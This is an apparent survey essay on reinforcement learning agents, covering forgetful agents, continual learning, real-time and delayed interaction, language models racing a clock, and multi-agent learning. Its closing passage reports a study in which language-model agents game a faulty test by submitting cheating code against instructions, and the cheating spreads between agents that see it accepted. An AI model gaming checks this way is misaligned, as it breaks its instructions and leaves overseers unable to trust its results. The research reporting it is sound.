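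Every MDP has a best policy that never changes and never chooses at random. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells where this fails. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. One action is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and the other is correct everywhere else. The agent sees only the color of its cell, which doesn't settle which action is correct. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule from colors to actions has a return of about 4. Because nothing here is random, an agent that changed its rule on a schedule could be right every time, for a return of 10. In another of their examples, the agent observes nothing, and the best unchanging rule is to choose randomly between two actions, taking one of them about 39% of the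 time.

Sinha and Mahajan trace these oddities to forgetting. The agent may have lost information that it acted on a moment ago. Although there is only one decision maker, this makes the agent mathematically like a team whose members can't tell each other everything they know. Finding the best policy for such an agent therefore means coordinating the decisions it makes at different times.

Sutton's *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022) makes the summary one part of a larger model of the agent. Sutton argues that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share this model, which has four internal parts. Perception builds the agent's state from its experience, and the other parts choose actions, evaluate how well things are going, and predict what the world will do. This model is less exact than Hutter's or Dong and colleagues', but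 it requires more of an agent's internal structure. The careful policy from the first section, for instance, has no part that evaluates and no model of the world.

### A spotlight on the environment

None of these accounts of the agent is standard. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues blame the "environment spotlight", the field's habit of modeling environments and treating the agent as little more than a means of delivering a solution. Researchers have spent most of their effort on the environment. They have defined MDPs with hidden states, objects, linear structure or many agents, and each of these comes with theorems that others can use.

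*Three Dogmas* gives some examples of problems caused by this neglect. Researchers routinely distinguish model-based agents from model-free ones but struggle to define the difference precisely. They also have no general way to study how limits on memory or computation affect agents, since the usual theory includes no such limits. In an MDP the best policy is a property of the environment, so it is the same however much memory or computing power the agent has.

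The function λ could be considered a standard model of the agent, since Abel and his coauthors use it in their own 2023 paper and it is at least as general as an MDP. But λ describes only how an agent behaves. In the tiger problem, an agent that stores every sound it hears and an agent with a counter can have the same λ, although the first would eventually run out of memory. A model that shows what an agent has to remember must therefore include an agent state. Abel and his coauthors acknowledge that recent proposals agree on many points, but they leave open which parts an agent must have.

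Their second complaint is that researchers usually treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a good enough policy. They would like researchers to also study learning as adaptation that never ends.

### A world too big to learn

The first section dealt with an aging battery by adding the number of past recharges to the state. A real office has thousands of such details, such as who is on holiday and which vending machine is out of order, and no robot could keep track of them all. Khurram Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many problems the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent can neither perceive its full state nor represent the best action for every situation. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) call this "small agent, big world" in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How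 to Start It Again*, a podcast episode with Sutton and Javed, the two have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that an agent's approximations need constant updating because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator.

This can be true even if the world's rules never change. Suppose that cans pile up in the kitchen for 100 days, then in the lobby for 100 days, and so on forever. A robot that could count to 200 could learn this pattern once and be right every day. Now suppose the robot can store only one bit, which records where to search. If it always searches the same room, it finds cans half the time. If it changes its bit whenever it finds nothing, it is right 99 days out of 100. The small robot does best if it keeps updating its bit forever, because it can't store the pattern that would let it stop.

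*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the agent as a process that the environment runs, so the agent is always smaller than its environment, without an arbitrary cap on its memory. The problem is set up so that any such agent does worse if it stops learning. A later section discusses agents that are part of their own world.

### Agents that never stop learning

Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning in terms of agents that never stop learning. They begin with a set of simple agents, called a basis, and describe any other agent as switching between members of the basis in response to its history. An agent has stopped learning once it settles on one member and behaves like it from then on, and a continual learning agent is one that never settles. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents are continual learners.

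If the basis in the can example is "always kitchen" and "always lobby", the one-bit robot is a continual learner because it switches between the two forever. But if the basis also includes the rule "search the same room as yesterday unless it was empty", the robot has followed that rule since its first day and isn't learning. Abel and colleagues prove that nearly every continual reinforcement learning problem stops being one under some other basis. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers pick a basis they can build, such as all the weight settings of a particular neural network. A later section covers whether adapting is always relative to a choice of basis.

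They also ran a small experiment in a grid world with ten versions that differed in their walls and rewards. At each step, the world had a one in 1,000 chance of switching to another version, with no signal to the agent. A Q-learner that always corrected its estimates by a tenth of the error earned more, on average over 250 runs, than one whose corrections shrank to zero. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires shrinking corrections so that the estimates settle, but here the estimates had to keep changing as the world switched.

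Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field's habits all favor agents that stop learning. Researchers assume an MDP, look for its best policy, measure success by expected return, and test on games that restart. Each habit supports the others, so it is hard to drop only one. In real life, nobody can return to the state they were in before reading a given sentence, or estimate an expected return by starting over many times.

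They replace the MDP with a history process, which is the environment function e without the assumption that any situation recurs. They still let the agent group histories into a finite number of states of its own, but don't assume that these states have the Markov property.

For agents whose world never restarts, Bowling and Elelimy propose a different standard, hindsight rationality. An agent's regret for not changing its policy in some fixed way, such as always searching the kitchen, is how much more return it could have expected from each step onward with that change, averaged over the steps of its life. An agent is hindsight rational if its regret for every change on a chosen list goes to zero, whatever the environment. Regret is measured from situations the agent actually reached, so nobody has to restart the world, and an agent that acts randomly enough can estimate it from its own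 experience.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that this measure can't rank agents, because two agents reach different situations and each is graded only on the situations it reaches. The measure can also misjudge a single agent. If the can-collecting robot fell down a stairwell and couldn't get out, no change of policy would earn it any reward from then on, so its regret would go to zero. The robot would then count as doing well, although falling was a mistake by any sensible account of how to act.

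Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the history process to systems that people already use. Most of these learn first and then run with a fixed policy, as AlphaGo did against Lee Sedol. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning after its release if it can't represent or find the best policy and still receives a reward signal. They give four reasons why its world will change. The agent's actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes. The surroundings change by themselves, people revise the goals they set, and situations come up that never occurred in training. None of these reasons applies to checkers, which researchers have solved, so a fixed policy is enough there.

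Their strongest cases come from business. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began to match drivers with riders using a system that updates its value estimates after each match. Each match moves a driver, which changes the options for the next one. Lyft reported more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and about every two hours its makers train a new version on users' reactions. It makes 21% fewer suggestions than before, and programmers accept them 28% more often. A better algorithm could account for part of these gains, so the cleanest test would compare each system with a copy of itself that has stopped learning.

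Between releases, the version of Cursor Tab that a programmer uses acts on the code in front of it but does not learn from the programmer's responses. Learning happens when the company uses those responses to train the next version. The continual learner in this case is the whole system of users, records and training runs, including the program on the programmer's screen.

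## What if the world does not wait for the agent?

The agents in the previous section were small, but their environments did not change until they acted. The agent facing the two doors could spend a week calculating which one to open without any time passing in the problem. Reinforcement learning researchers call this turn-based interaction. In real-time interaction, the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses.

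The assumption that the world waits is easy to miss because it is part of the notation. In p(s′, r | s, a), the letter s stands both for the state the agent looked at when it chose a and for the state in which a takes effect, and these are the same only if the state doesn't change in between. This holds for chess without a clock, but not for the pole on the cart, which keeps falling while the controller works out which way to push.

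Sutton and Barto point out that steps can be successive stages of decision making rather than fixed intervals of time, so one step could last a second and the next an hour. This helps with decisions that come at irregular times, but the state must still stay the same between when the agent observes it and when the agent starts to act.

In practice, researchers pause the simulator while the agent chooses, or use a policy so fast that the delay hardly matters. Ramstedt and Pal call these methods tricks in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and propose a framework that does without them.

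### One step behind

In their framework the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action, and the environment spends that step carrying out the agent's previous choice. An agent that needs longer has to split its calculation into stages, and one that finishes early has to wait for the next step. Here is how the two kinds of interaction move from one step to the next:

turn-based: P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

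real-time: P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s, a)

The sum is over actions a. In the real-time line, the agent picks a′ based on s, but a′ takes effect in s′. The state of the whole system is now the pair (s, a), because what happens next depends on both s (the robot's battery level, for example) and the action a that the robot is already taking.

Suppose the can-collecting robot needs a full step to choose an action, and that recharging a full battery earns nothing and leaves it full. While the robot is searching, its battery drops from high to low. It has already chosen to search again, so the next search begins on a low battery. During that search it follows the careful policy and chooses to recharge next. If the battery lasts through the search, it still reads low when the trip to the charger begins, so the robot follows the same policy and chooses to recharge again. The second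 recharge wastes a step because the policy ignores the action the robot has already chosen.

With γ = 0.9, these are the expected returns from a full battery, with a search about to begin:

| Interaction | Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| turn-based | careful policy | 16.95 |
| real-time | careful policy, which looks only at the battery | 13.99 |
| real-time | best policy that looks at the battery and the current action | 15.12 |

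When the robot is searching on a low battery, the best real-time policy selects waiting as the next action, because the search may end in a rescue that recharges the battery anyway. If the battery is still low a step later, the policy selects recharging. Taking the current action into account recovers some of the reward lost to the lag, but not all of it.

### Moving the delay into the environment

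Ramstedt and Pal prove that real-time interaction is equivalent to turn-based interaction with a different environment. The new environment's state is a pair (s, a), where s is the original environment's state and a is a stored action. When the agent sends a′, the environment applies a to s, then stores a′ for the next step. This environment waits for the agent, but it produces the same states, actions and rewards, with the same probabilities, as the original does in real time.

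Conversely, a designer can fit a turn-based game like chess into the real-time framework by adding one bit to the state to record whose turn it is and letting the board change only on every other step. The two frameworks can therefore describe the same problems.

The theorem moves the agent's thinking time into the environment, much as a researcher can do with the shrinking of an Atari picture, so the agent itself chooses instantly. Sutton and Barto's control rule supports this, because a robot can't make its processor faster at will. Oddly, though, if the owner installs a processor that chooses in no time, the robot's environment changes, even though the office, the battery and the cans stay the same.

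Two equivalent problems can differ in how easily an algorithm learns them. In the augmented environment, the agent's current action first affects the reward after the next one. An ordinary learner has to discover this delay from data, so it needs two updates to learn what an action does. Ramstedt and Pal predicted that this would hurt Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading algorithm for controlling simulated bodies, and its returns fell when they ran it in real time.

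They then built a version, Real-Time Actor-Critic, whose formulas account for the environment storing each action for one step. In real time, it learned much faster than the original and reached higher returns. On four of six simulated bodies, including the two most complex, it even beat the original running in a world that waited. Ramstedt and Pal suspect that this came from a second change, which let one neural network both choose actions and estimate values. The comparison with the waiting world therefore measures more than the effect of timing.

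### Longer delays

A one-step delay is the simplest case of an older problem. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that receives each state Δ steps late. The standard solution is to treat the last state the agent received, together with the Δ actions it has chosen since, as the current state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this gives an ordinary MDP with the same best return as the delayed problem, so standard algorithms work on it unchanged. Rewards must also arrive late, or they would reveal information about states the agent hasn't yet received.

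*Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) notes that, if the delay is constant, receiving states on time but having actions take effect Δ steps late is equivalent to receiving states Δ steps late. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) extends the equivalence with turn-based interaction to action delays of any number of steps.

The new state space is much larger. With two battery levels, three actions and a delay of ten steps, the robot would have 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 states instead of two. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, prove that when actions take effect late, a policy based only on the original state can still earn the maximum reward without choosing actions at random. The policy may have to change over time, because a fixed policy of this kind is generally worse.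 The forgetful agents in the previous section also sometimes needed a rule that changed on a schedule, because they too acted on less than the full history.

### What extra processors can fix

In that work the delay usually comes from outside the agent, such as from a slow radio link. When the delay comes from the agent's own calculations, a designer can reduce it.

One remedy is for the agent to act first and learn afterward. A conventional learner often updates its estimates between receiving an observation and acting on it. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) reversed this order for robots on tasks such as making an emergency stop, which shortened their reaction time by about the duration of the update.

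Large neural networks need more than that, because choosing an action is itself slow. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, describe an environment that has a default behavior for every step on which the agent sends nothing. A game character might stand still, for instance. They measure the agent's regret against the best policy that acts on every step, and split it into three parts:

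| Source of regret | What causes it | Can more processes remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| learning | the agent has to explore, even in a world that waits | no, but it shrinks per second as the agent learns |
| inaction | the default behavior fills the steps between the agent's actions | yes |
| delay | each action responds to an old state | no, unless the environment is predictable |

If a game runs at 60 frames per second and a network needs ten frames to choose an action, a single copy of the network acts on one frame in ten, and the default behavior fills the other nine. In the worst case, the loss from those nine frames never shrinks, however well the network learns to play. But if ten copies start one frame apart, one of them finishes on every frame, and no frames are left to the default behavior. Riemer and colleagues found that the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to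 the time each takes to choose.

Every action still responds to a picture that is ten frames old. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least proportional to 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of steps that pass during the calculation. The world's predictability, p, is the probability of the most likely next state in the situation where that probability is lowest. When n is 10, the expression is about 0.10 if p is 0.99 and about 0.65 if p is 0.9. In a fully predictable world, p is 1 and the loss is zero.

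The agent can't fix this by adding its recent actions to the state, because when one copy starts calculating, the other nine haven't yet chosen the actions that will come before its own.

Riemer and colleagues tested the method on Game Boy and Atari games. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, single networks with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, while staggered copies scored much higher. In the Atari game Krull, which is predictable, large staggered networks beat the human score despite the delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, they had difficulty staying at human level. Each process had its own processor core, so these results show what is possible when hardware is plentiful.

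They also point out that Gym's interface doesn't suit this kind of experiment, because a real-time environment has to run as a separate program.

### Agents that choose how long to think

So far the agent has had no control over the delay. A person crossing a road does have some, and takes longer to decide when the cars are far away. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose how long to think in the same way. Its planner, like the one in AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, simulates possible continuations. The more it simulates, the better its moves become.

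A small network, the gate, decides how many frames the planner gets to plan, from one to four. Until the plan is ready, a fast "reflex" policy plays the game. The planner takes the reflex actions into account, so it plans for the state the game will be in when its move is made.

Mathematically, each thinking time is a single choice that lasts several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) had shown how to add such extended courses of action, which they called options, to an ordinary MDP. Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could lead to a regress. Muppidi and colleagues avoid this in practice by making the gate so small that its delay is negligible.

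The gate beat every fixed thinking time in all five games tested. In Tetris it scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed time, and in Pac-Man 2,370 against 2,149. In these two games the planner did the same amount of calculation per frame in every condition, so the gain came from using it at better moments. In Pac-Man the gate tended to choose one frame of thinking when a ghost was close and four when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris it moved at once on a nearly empty board and thought longer on a crowded one. When the researchers ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another, the scores stayed close to those in simulation without any retraining. However, the planner needs a perfect simulator of the game, and no robot has a perfect simulator of the office it works in.

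In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) go further and separate observations from actions altogether. On each small tick of time, the agent can start zero or more actions and the environment can send zero or more observations. An action can continue over many ticks while observations keep arriving. The usual loop is the special case with exactly one observation and one action per tick. Li and colleagues see the advantage of this framework as making timing explicit in the interface instead of leaving it in the state. They don't claim that it describes anything a POMDP with a larger state can't.

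In one experiment, a Q-learning agent had to solve tasks with deadlines and could choose among five ways of deliberating, from fast and careless to slow and accurate. An agent trained as if deliberation took no time chose the slowest way on 94% of tasks, and it missed 79% of its deadlines once deliberation did take time. An agent trained with deliberation taking time chose the slowest way on 21% of tasks and missed no deadlines.

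Another experiment used a language model as an office assistant that had to write a long document while emails with deadlines arrived. The assistant missed the deadline on 53% of emails when it read new mail only between pieces of writing, 44% when it checked at regular intervals, and 31% when emails could interrupt the writing.

### Language models against the clock

Language models that reason at length before acting are especially vulnerable when the world doesn't wait. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a test of leading models on real-time problems, gives the example of buying a ticket. The buyer must track whether the listing is still current, stop deliberating as the sale nears its end, and choose an action that will still be useful when it takes effect.

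*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tokens. Its games advance after the model has written a fixed number of tokens, and a default action applies if the model hasn't chosen by then. Gym's loop needs only a time limit and a default action to work this way. The paper compares three agent designs in three games: crossing a road, playing Snake, and cooking with a partner. A reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, scored 0.89 out of 1 on easy versions of the games but 0.15 on hard ones. A planning agent, which could reason across several steps, scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step, but its score fell to 0.05 as that limit shrank to 4,000.

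The third design, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. One reasons without interruption, while the other reads the unfinished reasoning and picks an action in time for each step. It scored 0.50 on the hard games and 0.58 at the fastest speed. Its lead also held when the researchers used a real clock instead of counting tokens. But they allowed about six minutes per step, and a person could easily cross a road if the cars moved that slowly.

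In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model than Wen and colleagues, and games that ran 80 times faster, advancing every 50 to 400 tokens. They trained the model, which has 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on three versions each of Snake and Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road, and kept a fourth version of each game for testing. A model trained in games that wait for the agent lost at least 97% of its reward when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50.

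They then made three changes to the training. The games ran in real time, new observations reached the model while it was still reasoning, and the games started slowly and sped up over the course of training. This table gives the share of the maximum reward in Snake as they added each change to the ones before:

| Training | Trained versions, 200 tokens per step | Trained versions, 50 tokens | New version, 50 tokens |
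|---|---|---|---|
| games that wait | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time games | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| + games that gradually speed up | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement at the fastest speed came from training in a world that moves. Receiving observations during reasoning helped most when the model had time to use them. Gradually increasing the speed helped a lot at 50 tokens on the versions the model had practiced, but only slightly on the new version.

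On the new version of Frogger at 50 tokens per step, the model trained in games that wait never made a bad move, but a car hit the frog in every game while the model was still thinking. Another model, trained to answer within a fixed limit, never ran out of time but lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The model with all three changes won 69% of its games, lost 19% by thinking too long, and lost 12% through bad moves.

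Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can slow down the physical world to train a robot gradually. They also measured time in tokens and tested one small model in two simple games.

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and change the program around it. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs several copies of a model at once and lets each read the others' internal memory directly, so one copy can take in new input while another reasons. In one test, the agent had to identify what was wrong with a running computer system from its logs. A model that read each log to the end before answering got 21 of 34 cases right. The asynchronous version got 19 right after reading, on average, 55% of the log. A single copy that could answer early got 16. Without explicit instructions to ignore unrelated problems, the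 agents' accuracy fell below 10%.

Yakushev and colleagues show that a model trained on turn-based conversation already has some ability to work in real time, at least when the program around it handles the timing. Schneider and colleagues found that training adds a great deal at high speed. In their tests on the versions used in training, AgileThinker lost 60% of its reward between the slowest speed and the fastest, while their own model lost 18%. But they built AgileThinker from a small model trained in games that wait, so the comparison doesn't show how well the design could work with a better model.

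### Does timing belong to the agent?

Muppidi and colleagues describe a real-time agent as a procedure that takes time to run, whereas the usual theory treats an agent as a function from states to actions. If they are right, the definition in the first section is incomplete because it leaves out how long the agent takes to choose an action.

Such a procedure still behaves like a function when viewed from outside. What it does on frame 40 depends on what it had received by some earlier frame, and the function λ, which maps histories to actions, need not depend on the latest observations. The interface needs only a clock and a rule for the frames on which the agent sends nothing, not a new definition of an agent. Ramstedt and Pal's theorem supports this, as does the concession by Li and colleagues that a POMDP with a larger state can describe the same problems.

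But a definition that ignores time can't explain why one agent succeeds and another fails. Suppose two programs compute the same policy for balancing the pole, one in a millisecond and the other in a minute. They are the same agent in a simulator that waits, but only the fast one keeps the pole up on a real cart. Russell and Subramanian separated the agent function from the program that implements it, and in real time the speed of the program and its machine limits which functions it can implement. If a designer counts the delay as part of the environment, a faster program looks like a change in the world, and the designer can't ask which program would do best on a given computer in a given world.

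The case for counting the delay as part of the environment is also weaker when the agent chooses how long to think, because it controls that choice. We can therefore decide whether something is an agent without considering timing, but to judge how well it can do, a designer has to specify the program, the machine it runs on, and the clock.

It is also not obvious whether the rule for silent frames, when the agent is still deciding, belongs to the agent or the environment. Riemer and colleagues assign the default behavior to the environment, whereas Muppidi and colleagues fill the same frames with a reflex policy inside the agent. If a car keeps going straight while its driver decides what to do, an observer could attribute this to either one. Researchers still have to fix the default before comparing two agents, because standing still while thinking is safe in an office but can be fatal on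 a road.

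## What happens when the environment contains other agents?

The textbook defines an agent's environment as everything outside the agent, which includes other agents. The steering agent inside the can-collecting robot was one example, and a second robot working in the same office would be another.

### Folding the others in

Suppose the office has only one charger, and the second robot occupies it a quarter of the time. When the first robot has a low battery and goes to recharge, it now gets a full battery with probability 0.75 and otherwise stays low. In general, if all the other agents follow fixed policies, agent i faces these dynamics:

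pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) p(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ denotes their policies, and the sum is over every combination of actions they could take. In the example, the sum is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1. Averaging the rewards in the same way gives an ordinary MDP. The careful policy is still the best one, but its value on a full battery falls from 16.95 to about 16.23. A charger that failed one time in four would produce the same numbers, so the first robot can find its best policy without knowing that the second robot exists.

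Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the "solipsistic" view, in which other agents can only be part of the environment and must therefore behave in a fixed way. Fixed behavior can still respond to the agent's actions. For example, a player who copies the agent's last move follows a fixed rule, and adding that move to the state makes the player part of the environment's ordinary dynamics.

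### When the others learn

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matching player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the other player gets the opposite. If the other player shows heads with probability q, the matching player's expected payoff from heads is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. When q is 0.8, heads has an expected payoff of +0.6 and tails −0.6. If q then moves to 0.2, these values swap, so the matching player's best policy changes from heads to tails even though the rules of the game are the same.

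An opponent that learns will make this kind of change. Once the matching player favors heads, the other player does better with tails, which gives the matching player a reason to switch to tails too. The policies are stable only if both players choose heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its policy alone.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of learners on a repeated version of the game. Each learner adjusted its policy to increase its return, as if the other's policy would stay the same. In 50 training runs, none of the pairs learned the equilibrium. Most learned nearly predictable strategies, which an opponent could easily exploit.

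*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning methods into five groups by how they deal with opponents that change. Methods in the first group ignore the change. One example is fictitious play, a method from 1951 in which a player counts how often the opponent has shown heads and plays the best response to that frequency. Suppose the player wins 1 for matching the opponent's coin and loses 1 otherwise. If the opponent shows heads 80% of the time for 1,000 rounds and then 20% of the time, the player needs about 1,000 more rounds before the count favors tails, and loses 0.6 per round on average until then. Methods in the second group discard old experience. A player who counts only the last 50 rounds would switch after about 25. Methods in the other three groups prepare for a particular kind of opponent, learn a model of the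 opponent, or model an opponent that is also modeling them.

An environment that contains a learning opponent still fits the most general definition of an environment, a function from histories to observations. The opponent's learning rule is a fixed function of what the opponent has experienced, so combining it with the rules of the game gives another function of the same kind. But the agent can no longer describe the situation with a small state that recurs. For the problem to be an MDP, the state would have to include whatever the opponent has learned, which the agent usually can't see. Watkins and Dayan's convergence guarantee for Q-learning therefore no longer applies.

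### Learning as if nobody else were there

Many researchers have used single-agent methods anyway, with mixed results. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) trained simulated hunters to chase prey on a grid. In one task, two hunters had to work together to corner either of two prey. Hunters that learned independently failed when they chased different prey. Tan then let each hunter observe its partner's position, while still treating the partner as part of the environment. These hunters learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to learn about, but they soon overtook the independent ones.

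Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied games in which two players receive the same reward. In one of them, each player picks one of three actions:

| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| A picks 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A picks 3 | −100 | 0 | 10 |

While B is still exploring at random, A's first and third actions give an average reward of −30, and its second gives about 0.67. A therefore learns to pick the second, and so does B for the same reason. They end up with 2 each round when they could have had 10, and neither can improve on this by changing its action alone.

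Claus and Boutilier prove that independent learners in such games settle on an equilibrium, as long as they explore less and less over time, but it may be a poor one. They also tested learners that observe both players' actions and estimate a value for each combination. Those estimates include the reward of 10, but the learners still choose according to what they expect the partner to do, so they usually did little better. In a version with a milder penalty, they reliably reached 10 once the researchers biased exploration toward actions that could yield a high reward if the partner cooperated.

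Results on harder games were more favorable to independent learning. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested it on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. They compared independent learners with MAPPO, which uses the same basic algorithm but judges each agent's situation using information about the whole battle. These are the median percentages of battles won, with the MAPPO figures coming from another group's work:

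| Battle | Independent learners | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 90 | 80 |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping made the difference. Clipping removes the incentive to change a policy too much in one update. For example, if an action that worked well had a probability of 0.5, the learner gains nothing in that update by raising it above 0.6. Each agent's teammates may then change slowly enough for it to adapt to them. Without clipping, independent learners did poorly on all six maps in that comparison, and lowering the learning rate didn't help.

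These battles also suit independent learning in other ways. The enemy is the game's built-in AI, which doesn't learn. All the agents receive the same reward and share one set of network weights, so each learns from the others' experience. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the battles may not contain traps like the one in the table of penalties, because units can coordinate in a series of easy steps.

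More recently, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, compared joint and independent learning in a small predator-prey world where agents differed in speed and stamina. Joint learning again had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even though the agents could observe everything. Joint learning can be hard partly because agents' actions combine in so many ways. Ten agents with four moves each have over a million joint actions.

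### Describing the others as agents

Other frameworks represent the other agents explicitly. The oldest is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and Littman brought to reinforcement learning. It has one set of states, like an MDP, but each player has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on everyone's actions. A player's best policy can therefore depend on what the other players do. It may also need to be random. Every MDP has a best policy that never chooses at random, but in matching pennies a player who always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who notices. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, is a version of Q-learning that assumes the opponent will try to minimize the learner's reward. In matching pennies, the best policy under that assumption is to show heads or tails at random with equal probability, which guarantees an average reward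 of 0 against any opponent.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) to an interactive POMDP, in which the hidden state includes a model of the other agent. The agent updates its beliefs about that model along with its beliefs about the world. The model can be as simple as a rule that picks actions at random, or it can describe the other agent as having beliefs and preferences and acting rationally on them.

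In one of their examples, two agents listen for the tiger at its two doors. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the doors at random. An agent that treats the other as noise might assume that each door has a 10% chance of opening at every step. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, its belief that the tiger is there is only 0.95, because the tiger may have moved between the two sounds. Opening the right-hand door is then worth about 4.8. But an agent that knows the other has the same payoffs and hears equally well can work out that the other won't risk opening a door after a single sound. The tiger can't have moved between the sounds, so the belief is 0.97 and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7.

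Modeling another agent's beliefs takes a lot of computation, because they may include beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the other's, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a fixed number of levels, and an agent at the bottom level again treats the others as noise in the environment. With ten candidate models at each of three levels, the agent still has to solve roughly 1,000 POMDPs.

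They also assume that no agent can directly observe or change another's beliefs. An agent can affect another's beliefs only by changing what the other observes, so each agent has a boundary that the others cannot cross directly.

Foerster and colleagues deal with learning directly. Their method, LOLA, takes into account how the other agent will learn. Suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policy weights, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase that quantity. A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to increase

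V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent will make in its next learning step. Since that step depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner can try to steer it.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests its method, LOLA, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get a reward of −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player therefore gets 1 more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, with an average reward of −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. In matching pennies, LOLA learners learned to play the equilibrium 98.8% of the time.

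To do this, LOLA needs the other agent's weights and information about how its return depends on them. Agents that had to infer each other's policies from behavior still learned to cooperate in a game about collecting colored coins, but less reliably. About 60% of the coins they picked up were their own color, compared with 80% when they had access to the weights.

| Framework | How it represents the other agent | What the agent needs besides its usual observations and rewards |
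|---|---|---|
| ordinary MDP | as part of the transition probabilities | nothing |
| stochastic game with minimax-Q | as a player with its own actions and reward | the other's actions |
| interactive POMDP | as a model inside the hidden state | a set of possible models |
| LOLA | as policy weights that will change | the other's weights and return, or estimates of them |

### One agent's output, another's observation

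Language models that work in teams usually don't learn in this sense, because their weights stay fixed while they work, but they can still affect each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one wrong test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, each agent could also read a file of code its teammates had submitted. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, even when the code was a cheat.

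When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The results varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

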